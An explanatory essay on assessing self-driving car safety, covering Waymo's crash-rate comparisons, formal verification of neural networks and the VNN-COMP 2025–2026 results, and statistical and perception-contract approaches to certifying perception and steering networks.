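*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) considers studies that account for mileage stronger evidence than raw incident reports, but notes that they are valid only if the benchmark matches the conditions in which the cars drive. The benchmark would have to be about 5.6 times too high for Waymo's injury result to disappear. Most of the objections below are reasonable, but none seems to account for an error that large.

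Waymo's human benchmark for injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, so a fleet could look safe just by driving on easier streets than the people it is compared with. Waymo says it addresses this by excluding motorways from both sides of the comparison and weighting the human crash rate by where its cars drive within each area. It cannot yet adjust for time of day, because the human mileage data are annual averages. The results also don't apply to motorways, where Waymo now operates, or to snow.

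People don't report every crash to the police, while Waymo must report even minor ones. To correct for this, Waymo raises the human injury crash rate, assuming that 32 per cent of injury crashes go unreported. That is a national estimate, and the true share may differ between cities. Removing the correction would only lower the estimated reduction in injury crashes from 82 to about 74 per cent. Waymo doesn't make this correction for airbag deployments or serious injuries, which probably understates its advantage on those outcomes.

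Waymo's cars are also newer than the average car, so some of the benefit could come from better brakes and driver assistance. The Swiss Re study tested this by comparing Waymo's cars with recent human-driven models. The reductions were still 86 per cent for property damage and 90 per cent for bodily injury.

The objection that the average includes drunk and distracted drivers is harder to answer. Waymo says it wants to measure its effect on current road safety, which makes the average the right comparison. But European and British law compare automated vehicles with competent and careful drivers, and nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. If such drivers had half the average rate of injury crashes, Waymo's reduction compared with them would be about 64 per cent.

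Waymo could also compare itself with professional drivers. It says there are no public data on ride-hailing crashes and mileage across a wide range of outcomes. However, Chen and Shladover (2024) included Uber drivers when they compared crash rates in San Francisco.

Waymo counts crashes regardless of who caused them, so its total includes cases where someone ran into a stationary Waymo car. This prevents the company from excusing crashes that its cars helped to cause, for instance by braking unexpectedly. Front-to-rear crashes account for 88 of the 183 injury crashes and fell by only 48 per cent, compared with 96 per cent for crashes between vehicles at junctions. The figures don't show how many of the 88 began with a Waymo car braking needlessly.

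Waymo's comparison omits crashes in which nothing touched its car, because police data don't include untouched vehicles either. If a Waymo car crossed the line to pass a van blocking its lane and an oncoming motorcyclist swerved into a ditch, the crash would not appear in the comparison.

An average can also hide a new kind of failure. If Waymo's cars had a fault that human drivers never have, and it caused ten more injury crashes, their reduction in such crashes compared with human drivers would fall only from 82 to 81 per cent. Waymo breaks its results down into 11 crash types, but these are based on human crashes. A car that hit a pedestrian and then dragged her, as Cruise's did, would add one pedestrian crash to the total, just like a car that hit her and stopped. Still, Waymo's cars have been in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been, which is a good reason to keep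 the service running. Regulators can still require the company to fix the fault.

### Conflicts that don't end in a crash

Crash rates reveal very little about how a car resolves conflicts between its objectives, because a car can resolve them badly without crashing. Waymo knew of no collisions from the school-bus fault when it recalled the cars, so the fault added nothing to any row of the table. The cars that froze at dark traffic lights and blocked other vehicles added nothing either. Crash rates also wouldn't show that a car had waited an hour behind a broken-down van.

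Low crash rates are evidence that the car's priorities aren't badly wrong in common situations. If Waymo's cars regularly put progress ahead of pedestrians' safety, they would be unlikely to have 93 per cent fewer crashes that injure pedestrians. But a car could rank its lesser aims in many ways and still have the same crash rate.

Recording what the car does in each encounter would be more informative. The 3/n bound works here too, with encounters in place of miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that its cars illegally pass fewer than one in 1,000 stopped school buses, a company would need 3,000 encounters without a violation, provided the software stayed the same. A large fleet could record that many encounters much sooner than it could drive 294 million miles, but outsiders could check the result only if the company published the number of encounters as well as the violations.

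## Proving a property of a neural network

Road and simulator tests cover only a sample of possible inputs, and a neural network that handles two similar inputs correctly may still fail on an input between them. Formal verification covers a whole set of inputs at once. It starts with a network f, a set of inputs X and a property that the output must have. A program called a verifier must then either prove that f(x) has the property for every x in X or find a counterexample, an input in X whose output lacks the property.

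Researchers have mostly studied local robustness, the property that a network's output stays correct for every input within a set distance of a given one. Suppose a network correctly recognises a stop sign in a colour picture of 30 by 30 pixels, which consists of 2,700 numbers. If each number may rise or fall by 1 or stay the same, there are up to 3^2,700 pictures to check, a figure with 1,289 digits. Nobody can test them all, but a verifier may be able to prove that the network recognises the sign in every one.

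### A network with two neurons

Such proofs are possible because a network is a long formula made of simple steps. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds the results and applies an activation function. A common activation function is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero.

Consider the network y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), where x is between −1 and 1. We want to prove that y is never more than 1.5. The method that needs the least computation tracks only the range of each quantity. Both x and −x are between −1 and 1, so each neuron's output is between 0 and 1, and y is at most 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property, because it allows both neurons to output 1 at the same time, which would require x to be both 1 and −1.

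Splitting the problem at x = 0 removes the difficulty. If x is between 0 and 1, then −x is not positive, so the second neuron outputs 0 and y is at most 1. If x is between −1 and 0, the first neuron outputs 0 and y is again at most 1. The two cases cover every input, so y never exceeds 1, which proves the property.

### How many cases there can be

A neuron is undecided if its input can be positive at some points in the set X and negative at others. Splitting on that neuron gives two cases, and the neuron is linear in each. With n undecided neurons there can be 2^n cases, which is about a thousand for 10 neurons and about 2 × 10^90 for 300.

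*Reluplex* (Katz et al., 2017) showed that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Almost all computer scientists believe that no algorithm can solve every instance of an NP-complete problem in time polynomial in its size. If they are right, every verifier will be impractically slow on some networks. But the result doesn't identify those networks, and a verifier may verify a particular large network quickly because most of its cases are impossible or easy to rule out together.

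One test of this comes from an annual contest between verifiers. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 networks that encode random logic puzzles from a standard NP-complete family. Four tools solved all 100, with a limit of about 100 seconds each. The puzzles had at most 100 variables, so the same tools could still fail on larger ones.

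Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but checking a proof that none exists may mean going through millions of cases. No known method keeps such proofs short in general.

### Reluplex and the aircraft networks

Katz and colleagues worked on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers had stored its decisions in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, and that size was a concern for certified aircraft hardware. They explored replacing the table with 45 small networks that together need less than 3 megabytes. Each network takes five numbers: the distance and direction of the other aircraft, its relative heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five options: continue as before, turn weakly left or right, or turn strongly left or right.

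Engineers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but this could not rule out a bad decision in an encounter they had not simulated. Each network had 300 ReLU neurons, too many for the verifiers of the time, which had handled networks with about 10 to 20.

Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for solving systems of linear equations and inequalities. It treats each neuron's input and output as separate variables and at first allows their values to be inconsistent, for example with an input of 0 and an output of 0.5. It then corrects the inconsistencies one at a time, splitting a neuron into two cases only after correcting it five times. Often, once it had split about a tenth of the neurons, the bounds on the variables determined which case applied to each of the rest.

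Two general-purpose solvers, Z3 and CVC4, solved none of eight simple problems within four hours each, while Reluplex solved every one in 93 seconds or less. The researchers then checked ten properties that matter for the aircraft. For 42 networks, they proved that the system never advises continuing as before in specified situations where the other aircraft is directly ahead. They proved another property, about distant and slower aircraft, for 41 networks, and the check timed out on four. The 41 proofs took about 110 hours and 1.5 million splits, or roughly 37,000 splits per network, a tiny fraction of 2^300.

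Verifiers have improved a lot since then. VNN-COMP still uses these networks, with a limit of 116 seconds per check, and in 2026 three tools solved all 186 checks. Part of the gain comes from faster hardware, but the leading tools also use a different method.

### Bounds that keep track of the input

The interval method failed on the two-neuron network because it ignored that both neurons depend on the same x. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) explains how the CROWN method avoids this by bounding each neuron with straight lines instead of fixed numbers.

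For x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2, the line joining its values at the two ends. Likewise, ReLU(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. Adding the two bounds gives y ≤ 1, because x cancels out. CROWN therefore proves the property without splitting anything.

The lower bound for each neuron can be any line through zero with a slope between 0 and 1, because such a line never rises above the ReLU. With a slope of ½ for both neurons, the lines cancel and give a lower bound of 0 for y, which is exact. With a slope of 1 for the first neuron and 0 for the second, the lower bound is x, which could be −1. An extension called α-CROWN adjusts these slopes by trial and improvement to get the tightest bounds it can.

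In a deep network, the gaps between the lines and the real neurons accumulate, and the final bound may be too loose to prove the property. If so, the verifier uses branch and bound. It splits a neuron or a range of inputs into two parts and computes new bounds for each. It discards any part whose bounds prove the property and splits the others again. It stops when no parts are left, it finds a counterexample or time runs out. Discarding one part can rule out a very large number of cases, and a graphics processor (GPU) can compute the bounds for thousands of parts in parallel.

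### The competition in 2025 and 2026

α,β-CROWN, a tool that combines these methods, has won VNN-COMP every year since 2021. The 2025 contest had seven ranked tools, 16 benchmarks in its regular track and nine in its extended track (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). NeuralSAT came second and PyRAT third. The 2026 contest had 13 tools, 24 regular benchmarks and six extended ones. Vibecheck, a new tool that two developers built in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool, came second. PyRAT stayed third and NeuralSAT fell to fourth.

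In the 2026 regular track, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of 3,373 problems, or 94 per cent. Vibecheck solved 92 per cent and PyRAT 79 per cent. Solving a problem means either proving the property or finding a counterexample. Nearly a third of the problems concern small text classifiers with about 4,000 parameters (the numbers set during training), and α,β-CROWN solved all of these. Without them, its share falls to 91 per cent. Because the benchmarks have changed since 2025, a higher or lower share would not by itself show whether verifiers had improved.

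The time limits ranged from 20 seconds to about an hour per problem, and the networks from a few hundred parameters to 138 million. A network's size is a poor guide to difficulty. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 problems for the largest network, an image classifier called VGGNet-16, though some of them let only a single pixel change. It proved only 123 of 200 properties for two vision transformers, which belong to the same broad family of networks as modern language models. These transformers had fewer than 80,000 parameters, and each number in the picture could change by at most 1 part in 255.

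Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this makes it less accurate. One benchmark uses networks trained this way to sort small photographs into ten categories. A network trained to withstand changes in brightness of up to 2 parts in 255 classified 84 per cent of test photographs correctly, and a verifier could prove that it was both correct and robust to such changes for 66 per cent. For a network trained to withstand changes of up to 8 parts in 255, which is still only 3 per cent, these figures were 57 and 35 per cent. A car maker could hardly accept such a loss of accuracy.

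### The benchmarks closest to driving

Four of the 2026 benchmarks use tasks that resemble parts of driving. The table gives the results for α,β-CROWN.

| Task | Problems | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising traffic signs | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Detecting objects in an image | 72 | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| Generating images of a vehicle ahead | 21 | 8 | 12 | 1 |
| Adaptive cruise control | 50 | 34 | 16 | 0 |

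The traffic-sign networks classify images, 30 to 64 pixels wide, of German road signs. No tool proved robustness for any of the 45 problems. The main reason is probably that the networks aren't robust, since α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to most of the properties. The networks are also unusual in that they store most of their weights as +1 or −1 to save memory and energy.

The object detector did much better, but the network is small and the property is weak. The network is a cut-down version of the YOLO detector, and its input images have 52 by 52 pixels, or 8,112 numbers. The camera image in NVIDIA's driving paper has 46 times as many. The property requires at least one of the network's boxes to keep reporting the same object. A detector could satisfy it and still report a second object that doesn't exist, which could make a car brake unnecessarily.

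The third benchmark uses five inputs instead of pixels: the distance to a vehicle and four numbers that vary the surroundings. One network generates a picture from these inputs, and another estimates the distance from the picture. The verifier checks that the estimate stays close to the chosen distance over small ranges of the five inputs. A proof about distance is more useful to an engineer than one about brightness. But the proof covers only pictures that the first network can generate, and a real camera may produce others.

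The set of inputs that a proof covers can be very small. In a benchmark from indoor robotics, where networks recognise objects while the camera moves slightly, α,β-CROWN proved 93 of 100 properties. The movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre, which a car at 50 km/h covers in less than a millionth of a second.

### Using more than one processor

These tools normally keep all the weights and bounds on one GPU, so its memory limits how large a network they can handle. In June 2026, Vorobyov and Ilyushin tested two ways of spreading the work over two GPUs.

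The first, tensor parallelism, divides both the weights and the calculations. It cut the peak memory on each GPU from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes for one very wide network. But the researchers used the crude interval method inside the divided parts to limit communication between the GPUs. This loosened the final bounds on a six-layer network by about 750 or more. The bounds were still correct, but they would rarely be tight enough to prove a property.

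The second, fully sharded data parallelism, divides only the stored weights and briefly reassembles each layer for its part of the calculation. It produced the same bounds as a single GPU and cut peak memory by 34 to 39 per cent on wide networks. This saving disappeared once branch and bound began, because the method doesn't divide the adjustable slopes for all the parts under examination. In one network, those slopes took up about 1.5 gigabytes, while the weights took up 1.5 megabytes.

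Vorobyov and Ilyushin recommend dividing the slopes as well. This could allow verifiers to handle larger networks, but it would not reduce the number of cases. In the worst case, each additional undecided neuron doubles the work, so doubling the number of processors would let a verifier handle only one more undecided neuron in the same time.

### When the verifier is wrong

A verifier is sound if every property it reports as proved holds. Verifiers are complicated programs, and some contain errors. VNN-COMP gives 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for an incorrect one. In 2026, eight of the 13 tools in the regular track received at least one penalty. Agate received 955 penalties, NeuralSAT 94, and α,β-CROWN one.

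These penalty counts don't measure soundness directly because they combine false proofs with missing or invalid counterexamples. Agate's developer, for example, attributes its penalties to a late bug that spoiled its counterexamples. One benchmark tests soundness better because its designers hid counterexamples that ordinary searches tend to miss. NeuralSAT received eight of its penalties on that benchmark, and α,β-CROWN received its only one.

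The organisers can catch a false proof only if they know the answer in advance or another tool finds a counterexample. On the vision transformers, a tool called ACT reported proofs of all 200 properties, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. The benchmark's designers had already removed the problems they could find counterexamples for, and they warn that the benchmark may not reveal unsound tools. ACT may have been right every time, but it received ten penalties on other benchmarks, so I would not rely on its answers here.

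SobolBox raises the same problem. It samples inputs, searches near the most extreme outputs and reports a property as proved if it finds no violation. Its developer openly says that these results are unsound. It still got full marks on two benchmarks, where all 79 properties it reported as proved were counted as correct. Under these rules, guessing raises a tool's expected score whenever the chance of being right exceeds 15 in 16, which is far too low a standard for a car's brakes.

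The best remedy is for the verifier to write out its proof so that a much simpler program can check each step. Several research groups are working on this, and Ladner and colleagues list it as a long-term goal for the competition. Until then, an assessor could at least require two independently written verifiers to agree, although both may contain the same error because programmers often make similar mistakes.

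### Rounding

Most proofs apply to a network that calculates with exact real numbers, but the network in a car rounds each result. In ordinary 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100 million gives 100 million, because the format cannot store 100,000,001. Subtracting 100 million then gives 0, whereas subtracting it before adding the 1 gives 1. Two chips that add the same numbers in a different order can therefore produce different outputs from the same network.

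The verifier's own calculations can also involve rounding. Katz and colleagues rounded because exact arithmetic was at least ten times slower. They monitored the accumulated error and corrected it when it grew too large, but acknowledged that this did not guarantee soundness. PyRAT's developers say their tool accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor.

VNN-COMP changed its rules on rounding in 2026. Earlier contests accepted counterexamples that slightly broke the input limits, so one tool could prove a property and another refute it, and the rules would accept both results. A counterexample must now respect the input limits exactly. If its output violates the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the organisers don't treat another tool's proof as false.

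Rounding error seems to have affected the results for adaptive cruise control. α,β-CROWN reported 34 of the 50 properties as proved, and Vibecheck and PyRAT each reported counterexamples to 17. Since 34 and 17 add up to 51, at least one property was reported both as proved and as having a counterexample, and none of these tools lost points. An engineer can avoid most such conflicts by proving a stricter property than the car needs, with a margin larger than any plausible rounding error.

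### A property worth proving

A correct proof is useful only if the property matters. Katz and colleagues tested the property that the aircraft networks never rate "continue as before" as the worst option for a distant, slower aircraft, and it failed on 35 networks. The verifier had worked correctly, but the property was faulty, and the researchers later judged the behaviour acceptable. The networks strongly prefer to repeat their previous advice, so an aircraft already turning may be told to keep turning.

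Local robustness has a different weakness, because each proof covers only inputs near one example. A proof for one picture of a stop sign does not apply to the same sign seen from another angle or under snow, and it does not show that the car will stop.

In *Vancomycert*, Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026) connect a property of a network to the safety of a whole system. Their network chooses doses of an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys if its concentration in the blood is too high. They want to show that the concentration never exceeds a safe limit, however long the treatment lasts. A network verifier cannot prove this alone, because it checks one input and one output at a time and has no model of the patient's body.

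The proof therefore has two parts. The verifier shows that whenever the concentration is within the limit, the network picks a dose that will keep it there, even at the dose's peak effect. A second program, the proof assistant Rocq, checks a mathematical argument that this keeps the concentration within the limit indefinitely, because each decision then starts from a safe concentration.

The result still depends on a simplified model of how the body absorbs and removes the drug. The theorem also treats the patient's temperature and white blood cell count as fixed, although both change during treatment and influence the dose. To cover later doses, the network property would have to hold for all possible values of both. A network that never gave any antibiotic would also satisfy the safety property, so somebody has to show separately that the treatment works.

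The same approach could suit a network that controls the distance to the vehicle ahead. The verifier would show that if the car can stop in time now, it will still be able to after carrying out the network's next command. A separate proof would extend this to the whole journey, given assumptions about the brakes and how hard the vehicle ahead can slow down. A parked car would also satisfy this property, so the engineers would need another one about making progress. The proof would also assume that the measured distance is correct, but that distance comes from a perception network for which nobody has a complete specification.

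## Why perception and end-to-end driving lack a provable specification

To prove that a perception network is right, engineers need a precise statement of what it must do. *CAMUS* (2019) states what certification would require: for any image containing pedestrians, whatever the weather or camera angle, the system detects and avoids all of them. A verifier needs a mathematical description of "any image containing pedestrians", and nobody knows how to write one.

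### From pedestrians to pixels

*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) tries to define a pedestrian with rules. An object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, properly connected and standing up, is almost certainly a pedestrian. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, because it excludes people in wheelchairs and people whose heads are hidden. Being less than 8 feet (2.4 metres) tall is necessary but not sufficient, because most dustbins are also shorter than that. A complete specification needs conditions that are both necessary and sufficient.

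These rules also describe people, but the network's input is pixels. A leg can be any colour and fill 3,000 pixels or 30, so "has two legs" would itself have to be specified in terms of pixels. *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2019) describes the same problem for the condition "the road strongly bends to the right". If the verifier instead checks every possible combination of pixel values, it always finds counterexamples, but experts reject them because they look nothing like camera images.

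An easier requirement is "detect obstacles within 10 metres". The 2018 report describes this as specifiable, because lidar and radar can measure whether something is there, and a car that avoids every obstacle also avoids every pedestrian. But such a car would brake for a drifting plastic bag. It also couldn't follow the German rule to put human life first when it can't avoid a collision, because it couldn't tell a person from a parked car.

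Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, point out that using labelled images in place of a specification conflicts with ISO 26262, the main standard for malfunctions in vehicle electronics, which assumes that engineers have fully specified each component. A million labelled images define the correct output for only those images, so two networks can agree on every training image and disagree on a new one.

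Engineers can still write partial specifications. For instance, moving a pedestrian slightly to the right in an image shouldn't change whether the network detects one, and nothing over 8 feet tall should count as a pedestrian. These rules also apply to unlabelled images, so they add to what the training set specifies. However, a network that never reports a pedestrian satisfies both rules.

A second network could also serve as the specification. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) suggests that regulators or testing bodies such as Germany's TÜV could supply reference networks. A verifier might then prove that a driving network brakes whenever the reference network recognises a pedestrian. The proof would not cover pedestrians the reference network misses. *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025)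 has a similar weakness, because it represents "images of a right turn" as a region in a network's compressed description of images, and nobody can show that the region contains all such images.

### What a robustness proof leaves out

Local robustness avoids the problem of definition by starting from one labelled image and considering only small changes to it. These include most sensor noise, but not fog, glare or nightfall, which change many pixels by large amounts. *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) studied 72 disturbances of camera images and lidar scans, such as motion blur and snow. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) found that small changes in the sun's height could strongly affect how well a system detected a stop sign.

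Allowing larger pixel changes doesn't help. Suppose fog changes pixels by up to 30 per cent of the brightness range, and a pedestrian's coat is 20 per cent darker than the road behind her. A set that allows every pixel to change by 30 per cent includes the foggy image, but also an image in which the road's colour replaces the pedestrian. The right answer for that image is "no pedestrian", so the property is false and no verifier can prove it. *Testing Between the Test Cases* (Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher, 2026) points out that a set large enough to contain a night image also contains images that no camera can form.

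If a pedestrian in dark clothes at night differs from the background by only 2 parts in 255, a change of that size can remove her from the image. A network therefore cannot be right about both the image with her and the image without her while also being robust to such changes around both.

A robustness proof also needs a labelled example to start from, so it provides no evidence about types of object missing from the labelled data. It can hold even when the network gives the right answer for the wrong reason. Salay and colleagues warn that training may pick up incidental details of the training set. If most pedestrians in the training images are on marked crossings, for example, a network might learn to detect the stripes. Small pixel changes leave the stripes visible, so the proof succeeds, but the network may miss pedestrians who cross elsewhere.

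### Errors that matter and errors that don't

Even if engineers could prove that a detector reports every pedestrian within 60 metres, the car could still hit one because it predicts her path wrongly or brakes too late. But missing her in a single image at 60 metres will probably do no harm, because at ten images a second, a car at 50 km/h moves only 1.4 metres before the next image.

Steering shows the same pattern. In Ghalan and colleagues' simulator, a car travelling at 20 mph (32 km/h) has 67 centimetres to spare on each side of its lane. By their formula, a steady steering error of 0.84 degrees uses up this margin in 1.85 seconds. An error ten times as large moves the car only 16 centimetres if it lasts a fifth of a second and is followed by an equal error in the other direction. When the researchers judged each network by its performance on its worst single image, they rejected networks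 that drove cleanly.

A perception contract tries to separate the errors that matter from those that don't. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, define it as a function M that gives a set M(x) of acceptable estimates for each true state x of the car. It must meet two conditions over a set R of safe states:

- Conformance: for every state x in R and every environment under consideration, the network's estimate is in M(x).
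- Correctness: for every state x in R and every estimate in M(x), the controller's response keeps the car in R.

If both conditions hold, a car that starts in R never leaves it.

Suppose a car approaches a stationary van at 50 km/h and updates its distance estimate every tenth of a second. It brakes at 4 metres per second squared once the estimate is 30 metres or less, and needs 24.1 metres to stop. If the estimate is never more than 3 metres too long, the car starts braking with at least 25.6 metres left. If the estimate can be 5 metres too long, the car may start with only 23.6 metres left and hit the van. At 60 metres, an error of 20 metres is harmless, because the car wouldn't brake at an estimate of 40 or 80 metres. A contract can therefore allow larger errors when the van is further away.

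Engineers can often prove correctness, because it concerns only the car's motion and the controller. *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (2021) constructs the set of acceptable estimates from what engineers already know about the safety of a car with perfect measurements. Conformance is much harder to prove, because it concerns the real network in every environment. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that researchers check it only on data. The safety proof therefore assumes that the data include the worst errors the network will make.

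This assumption may have failed in their own experiment, where they used the contract in reverse while a simulated car drove. They worked out which true states could have produced each estimate and responded to the most dangerous one. In 45 cruise-control scenarios that had ended unsafely, this correction kept the car safe in 33 and increased journey times by an average of 2.8 per cent. They think the other 12 may have failed because the contract, which they had learned from data, did not cover all the network's errors.

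*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to measure how well the assumptions still fit in a new environment. For example, a model of the whole system might show that the risk of an accident on a trip is at most 1 per cent as long as perception errs on 2 to 4 per cent of images. Engineers then check 1,000 independent images from a new city. If 30 are wrong, and the engineers began with no view about the error rate, the probability that the rate is between 2 and 4 per cent is about 93 per cent. If 50 are wrong, that probability is about 5 per cent.

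The guarantee is therefore that, with 93 per cent probability, the accident risk is at most 1 per cent. Stating both probabilities is more honest than giving a single figure that assumes nothing has changed, but engineers need data from the new environment to calculate the guarantee. Peper and colleagues tested the method on a synthetic navigation task and a simulated car that builds up speed to climb a hill, both far simpler than street driving.

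### Modelling what the camera can see

Another approach is to describe the possible images with a model that generates them. In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) applied this approach to a network that steers a taxiing aircraft. They trained a generator on 10,000 simulated images from a 200-metre stretch of runway. The generator takes the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading and two numbers for other variation, such as how much of a painted dash is visible, and produces an image of 8 by 16 pixels.

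The Stanford group then joined the generator to the steering network, so that the verifier had four inputs to handle instead of 128 pixels. They divided the aircraft's possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells. For each cell, the verifier bounded the steering commands the network could give, and the researchers calculated which cells the aircraft could reach next. They repeated this calculation step by step, a method called closed-loop reachability, and proved that an aircraft starting anywhere on the runway with a heading error below 10 degrees would be near the centre within 16 seconds and stay there.

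This result concerns the aircraft's path, which bears on safety much more directly than a property of one image does. But, like the proofs about generated pictures of a vehicle ahead, it holds only for images that the generator can produce. The researchers measured how far each training image was from the nearest generated one, and the worst mismatch was a slight change in the angle of the runway's edge line. This suggests that the generator can closely reproduce images like those in the training set, but it provides no evidence about rain, dusk or fresh skid marks, which the generator was not trained to produce.

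A hand-built simulator could replace the generator, and *CAMUS* proposes verifying the simulator and the network together. *Abstract Rendering* (2025) comes close to this by bounding all the images that a moving camera could record in a 3D model of a scene. The proof assumes that the model matches the real place, so it doesn't cover a pedestrian who is missing from the model. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) notes that there is still no established mathematical method for describing the range of real images a system might encounter.

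### When there is no perception output

A perception contract needs an output with a meaning, such as "30 metres to the van". A network that maps images straight to steering commands has no such output, so engineers cannot specify how much perception error to allow. They may find a part of the trained network that seems to detect lanes, but Salay and colleagues point out that retraining on slightly different data can change this structure arbitrarily, so a proof about that part would no longer apply. The same researchers recommended that ISO 26262 not encourage end-to-end driving.

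Many end-to-end systems, including Waymo's, also output a list of objects, but a proof about the list may not apply to the trajectory. If the planner receives thousands of other numbers from the perception layers, the trajectory can be wrong even when the list is correct. A guarantee about the list would apply to the trajectory if the planner used only the list, but this would discard much of the information that end-to-end training is meant to preserve.

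End-to-end steering has one advantage for verification. Its output is an angle, so engineers can calculate where the car will go and require it to stay in its lane, but they still have to describe the input images.

### Proving steering between the test cases

Ghalan and colleagues' September 2026 study describes them by blending. The team trained four small steering networks in the CARLA simulator, two for a highway and two for an urban main road with tighter bends. On each road, one network learned only from clear conditions and the other also from fog, night and low sun. The networks had between 5,152 and 101,888 ReLU neurons and controlled only the steering, while separate software held the speed at 20 mph.

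At regular positions along each road, the researchers rendered the same view in clear conditions and, for instance, in fog. They then defined a range of images between the two:

image(s) = clear + s × (fog − clear), with s from 0 to 1.

The verifier therefore had one unknown at each position, the strength s, instead of thousands of pixels. It used the CROWN method to bound how far the steering could shift from its value on the clear image for any s. The researchers averaged this shift over the whole road and compared it with the steady 0.84-degree error that would take the car out of its lane. Testing every combination of ten strengths at the main road's 133 positions would take 10¹³³ drives, whereas computing the bound took a few minutes on one graphics processor.

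| Road | Training | Fog | Night | Low sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | Clear only | Proved; stayed in lane | Not proved; left lane | Not proved; left lane |
| Highway | All conditions | Proved; stayed in lane | Proved; stayed in lane | Proved; stayed in lane |
| Main road | Clear only | Not proved; left lane | Not proved; left lane | Not proved; left lane |
| Main road | All conditions | Not proved; stayed in lane | Not proved; stayed in lane | Proved; stayed in lane |

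The car stayed in its lane in all five cases where the bound was within the tolerance, and left it in five of the other seven. The highway results are weaker evidence than the main-road results, because the researchers used highway drives to choose the 1.85 seconds in their formula and then kept that value for the main road.

The study tested a network that had learned only clear conditions on the main road. In full fog, its average steering error was 69 per cent of the tolerance, so it would have passed a check at full strength alone. At 41 per cent fog, the error was 101 per cent. In low sun, the error was 37 per cent at full strength and 187 per cent at an intermediate strength. Ghalan and colleagues conclude that the failure lay between the test cases.

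However, the car left its lane on laps in full fog and full low sun, so errors at intermediate strengths cannot explain those failures. The average error at full strength was within the tolerance, but averaging over the whole road may hide errors at a few difficult places, such as bends. The certificate proves only that the average steering shift stays within a limit, which does not guarantee that the car stays in its lane. Nobody has yet driven the car at intermediate strengths to see whether the predicted failures happen.

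The tolerance also allows the disturbance to use up the whole 67 centimetres, even though the network trained on all conditions already strayed by up to 40 centimetres on the main road in clear weather. In low sun, where it passed verification, the network strayed by 67 centimetres, which left essentially no margin.

In fog and at night, the same network stayed in its lane, but there was no proof that it always would. No single strength of fog or darkness caused it to exceed the tolerance, but a combination of strengths that varied from one position to the next exceeded it by about 20 per cent. Real fog is patchy, but it is very unlikely that every patch would push the steering in the same direction.

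Using blended images to represent intermediate conditions is an assumption. A blend of a clear image and a foggy one is not quite what a camera records in thinner fog, and a blend of day and night images does not reproduce dusk. The study also left out rain, snow, glare and the main road's two junctions. It shows that a verifier can cover a continuous range of conditions for a small steering network, but the extension to real weather remains unproved.

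### Guarantees from samples

Statistical methods don't depend on the network's internals, so they also work on large networks. Conformal prediction, for example, adds a margin of error to a network's estimates. Suppose engineers have 999 images with known distances to the vehicle ahead, none of which they used in training. They sort the network's distance errors by size, and the 950th smallest is 2.4 metres. For a new image, the system reports its estimate plus or minus 2.4 metres.

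The interval is guaranteed to contain the true distance with a probability of at least 95 per cent, averaged over random choices of the 999 images and the new one. The guarantee holds if all 1,000 images come from the same source in random order, because the new error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000 and so has a 95 per cent chance of being among the smallest 950.

In fog, the new error is likely to be larger than most of the others, so the ranks are no longer equally likely and the guarantee fails. Even without a shift in conditions, the guarantee applies only to average coverage, which can hide poor coverage in some conditions. If 90 per cent of images are from daytime and 10 per cent from night, coverage of 99 per cent by day and 60 per cent at night still averages about 95 per cent. Even when a 95 per cent guarantee holds, with a camera taking ten images a second,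 the interval may miss the true distance about once every two seconds.

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, April 2026) proposes a certificate for much rarer failures. An authority sets an acceptable failure probability δ and a range of disturbances ε, such as glare or scratches on the lens. The developer draws random images that the network classifies correctly, disturbs each one many times and records the network's confidence in its strongest wrong answer. If these confidences fit a bell curve, sometimes after a transformation, the curve gives the probability that a disturbance changes the answer. The developer averages this probability over the images and adds a margin for sampling error.

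The method guarantees, with a stated confidence such as 99 per cent, that a random disturbance within ε makes the network misclassify an image with an average probability of at most δ. Because the method starts from images that the network classifies correctly, a detector that misses half of all pedestrians in undisturbed images could still get a certificate.

Levy and Perl illustrate the method with automatic emergency braking and a δ of one in a billion per hour, but they report no measured failure rate. Under Hoeffding's inequality, which they use, shrinking the sampling margin to one in a billion at 99 per cent confidence would require about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images. Processing them at a million images a second would take about 73,000 years. The bell curve is also hard to trust at this level, because a one-in-a-billion event is six standard deviations from the mean, where a realistic sample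 has no data. In addition, the method gives a probability per disturbed image, while δ is per hour, and a camera taking ten images a second produces 36,000 an hour.

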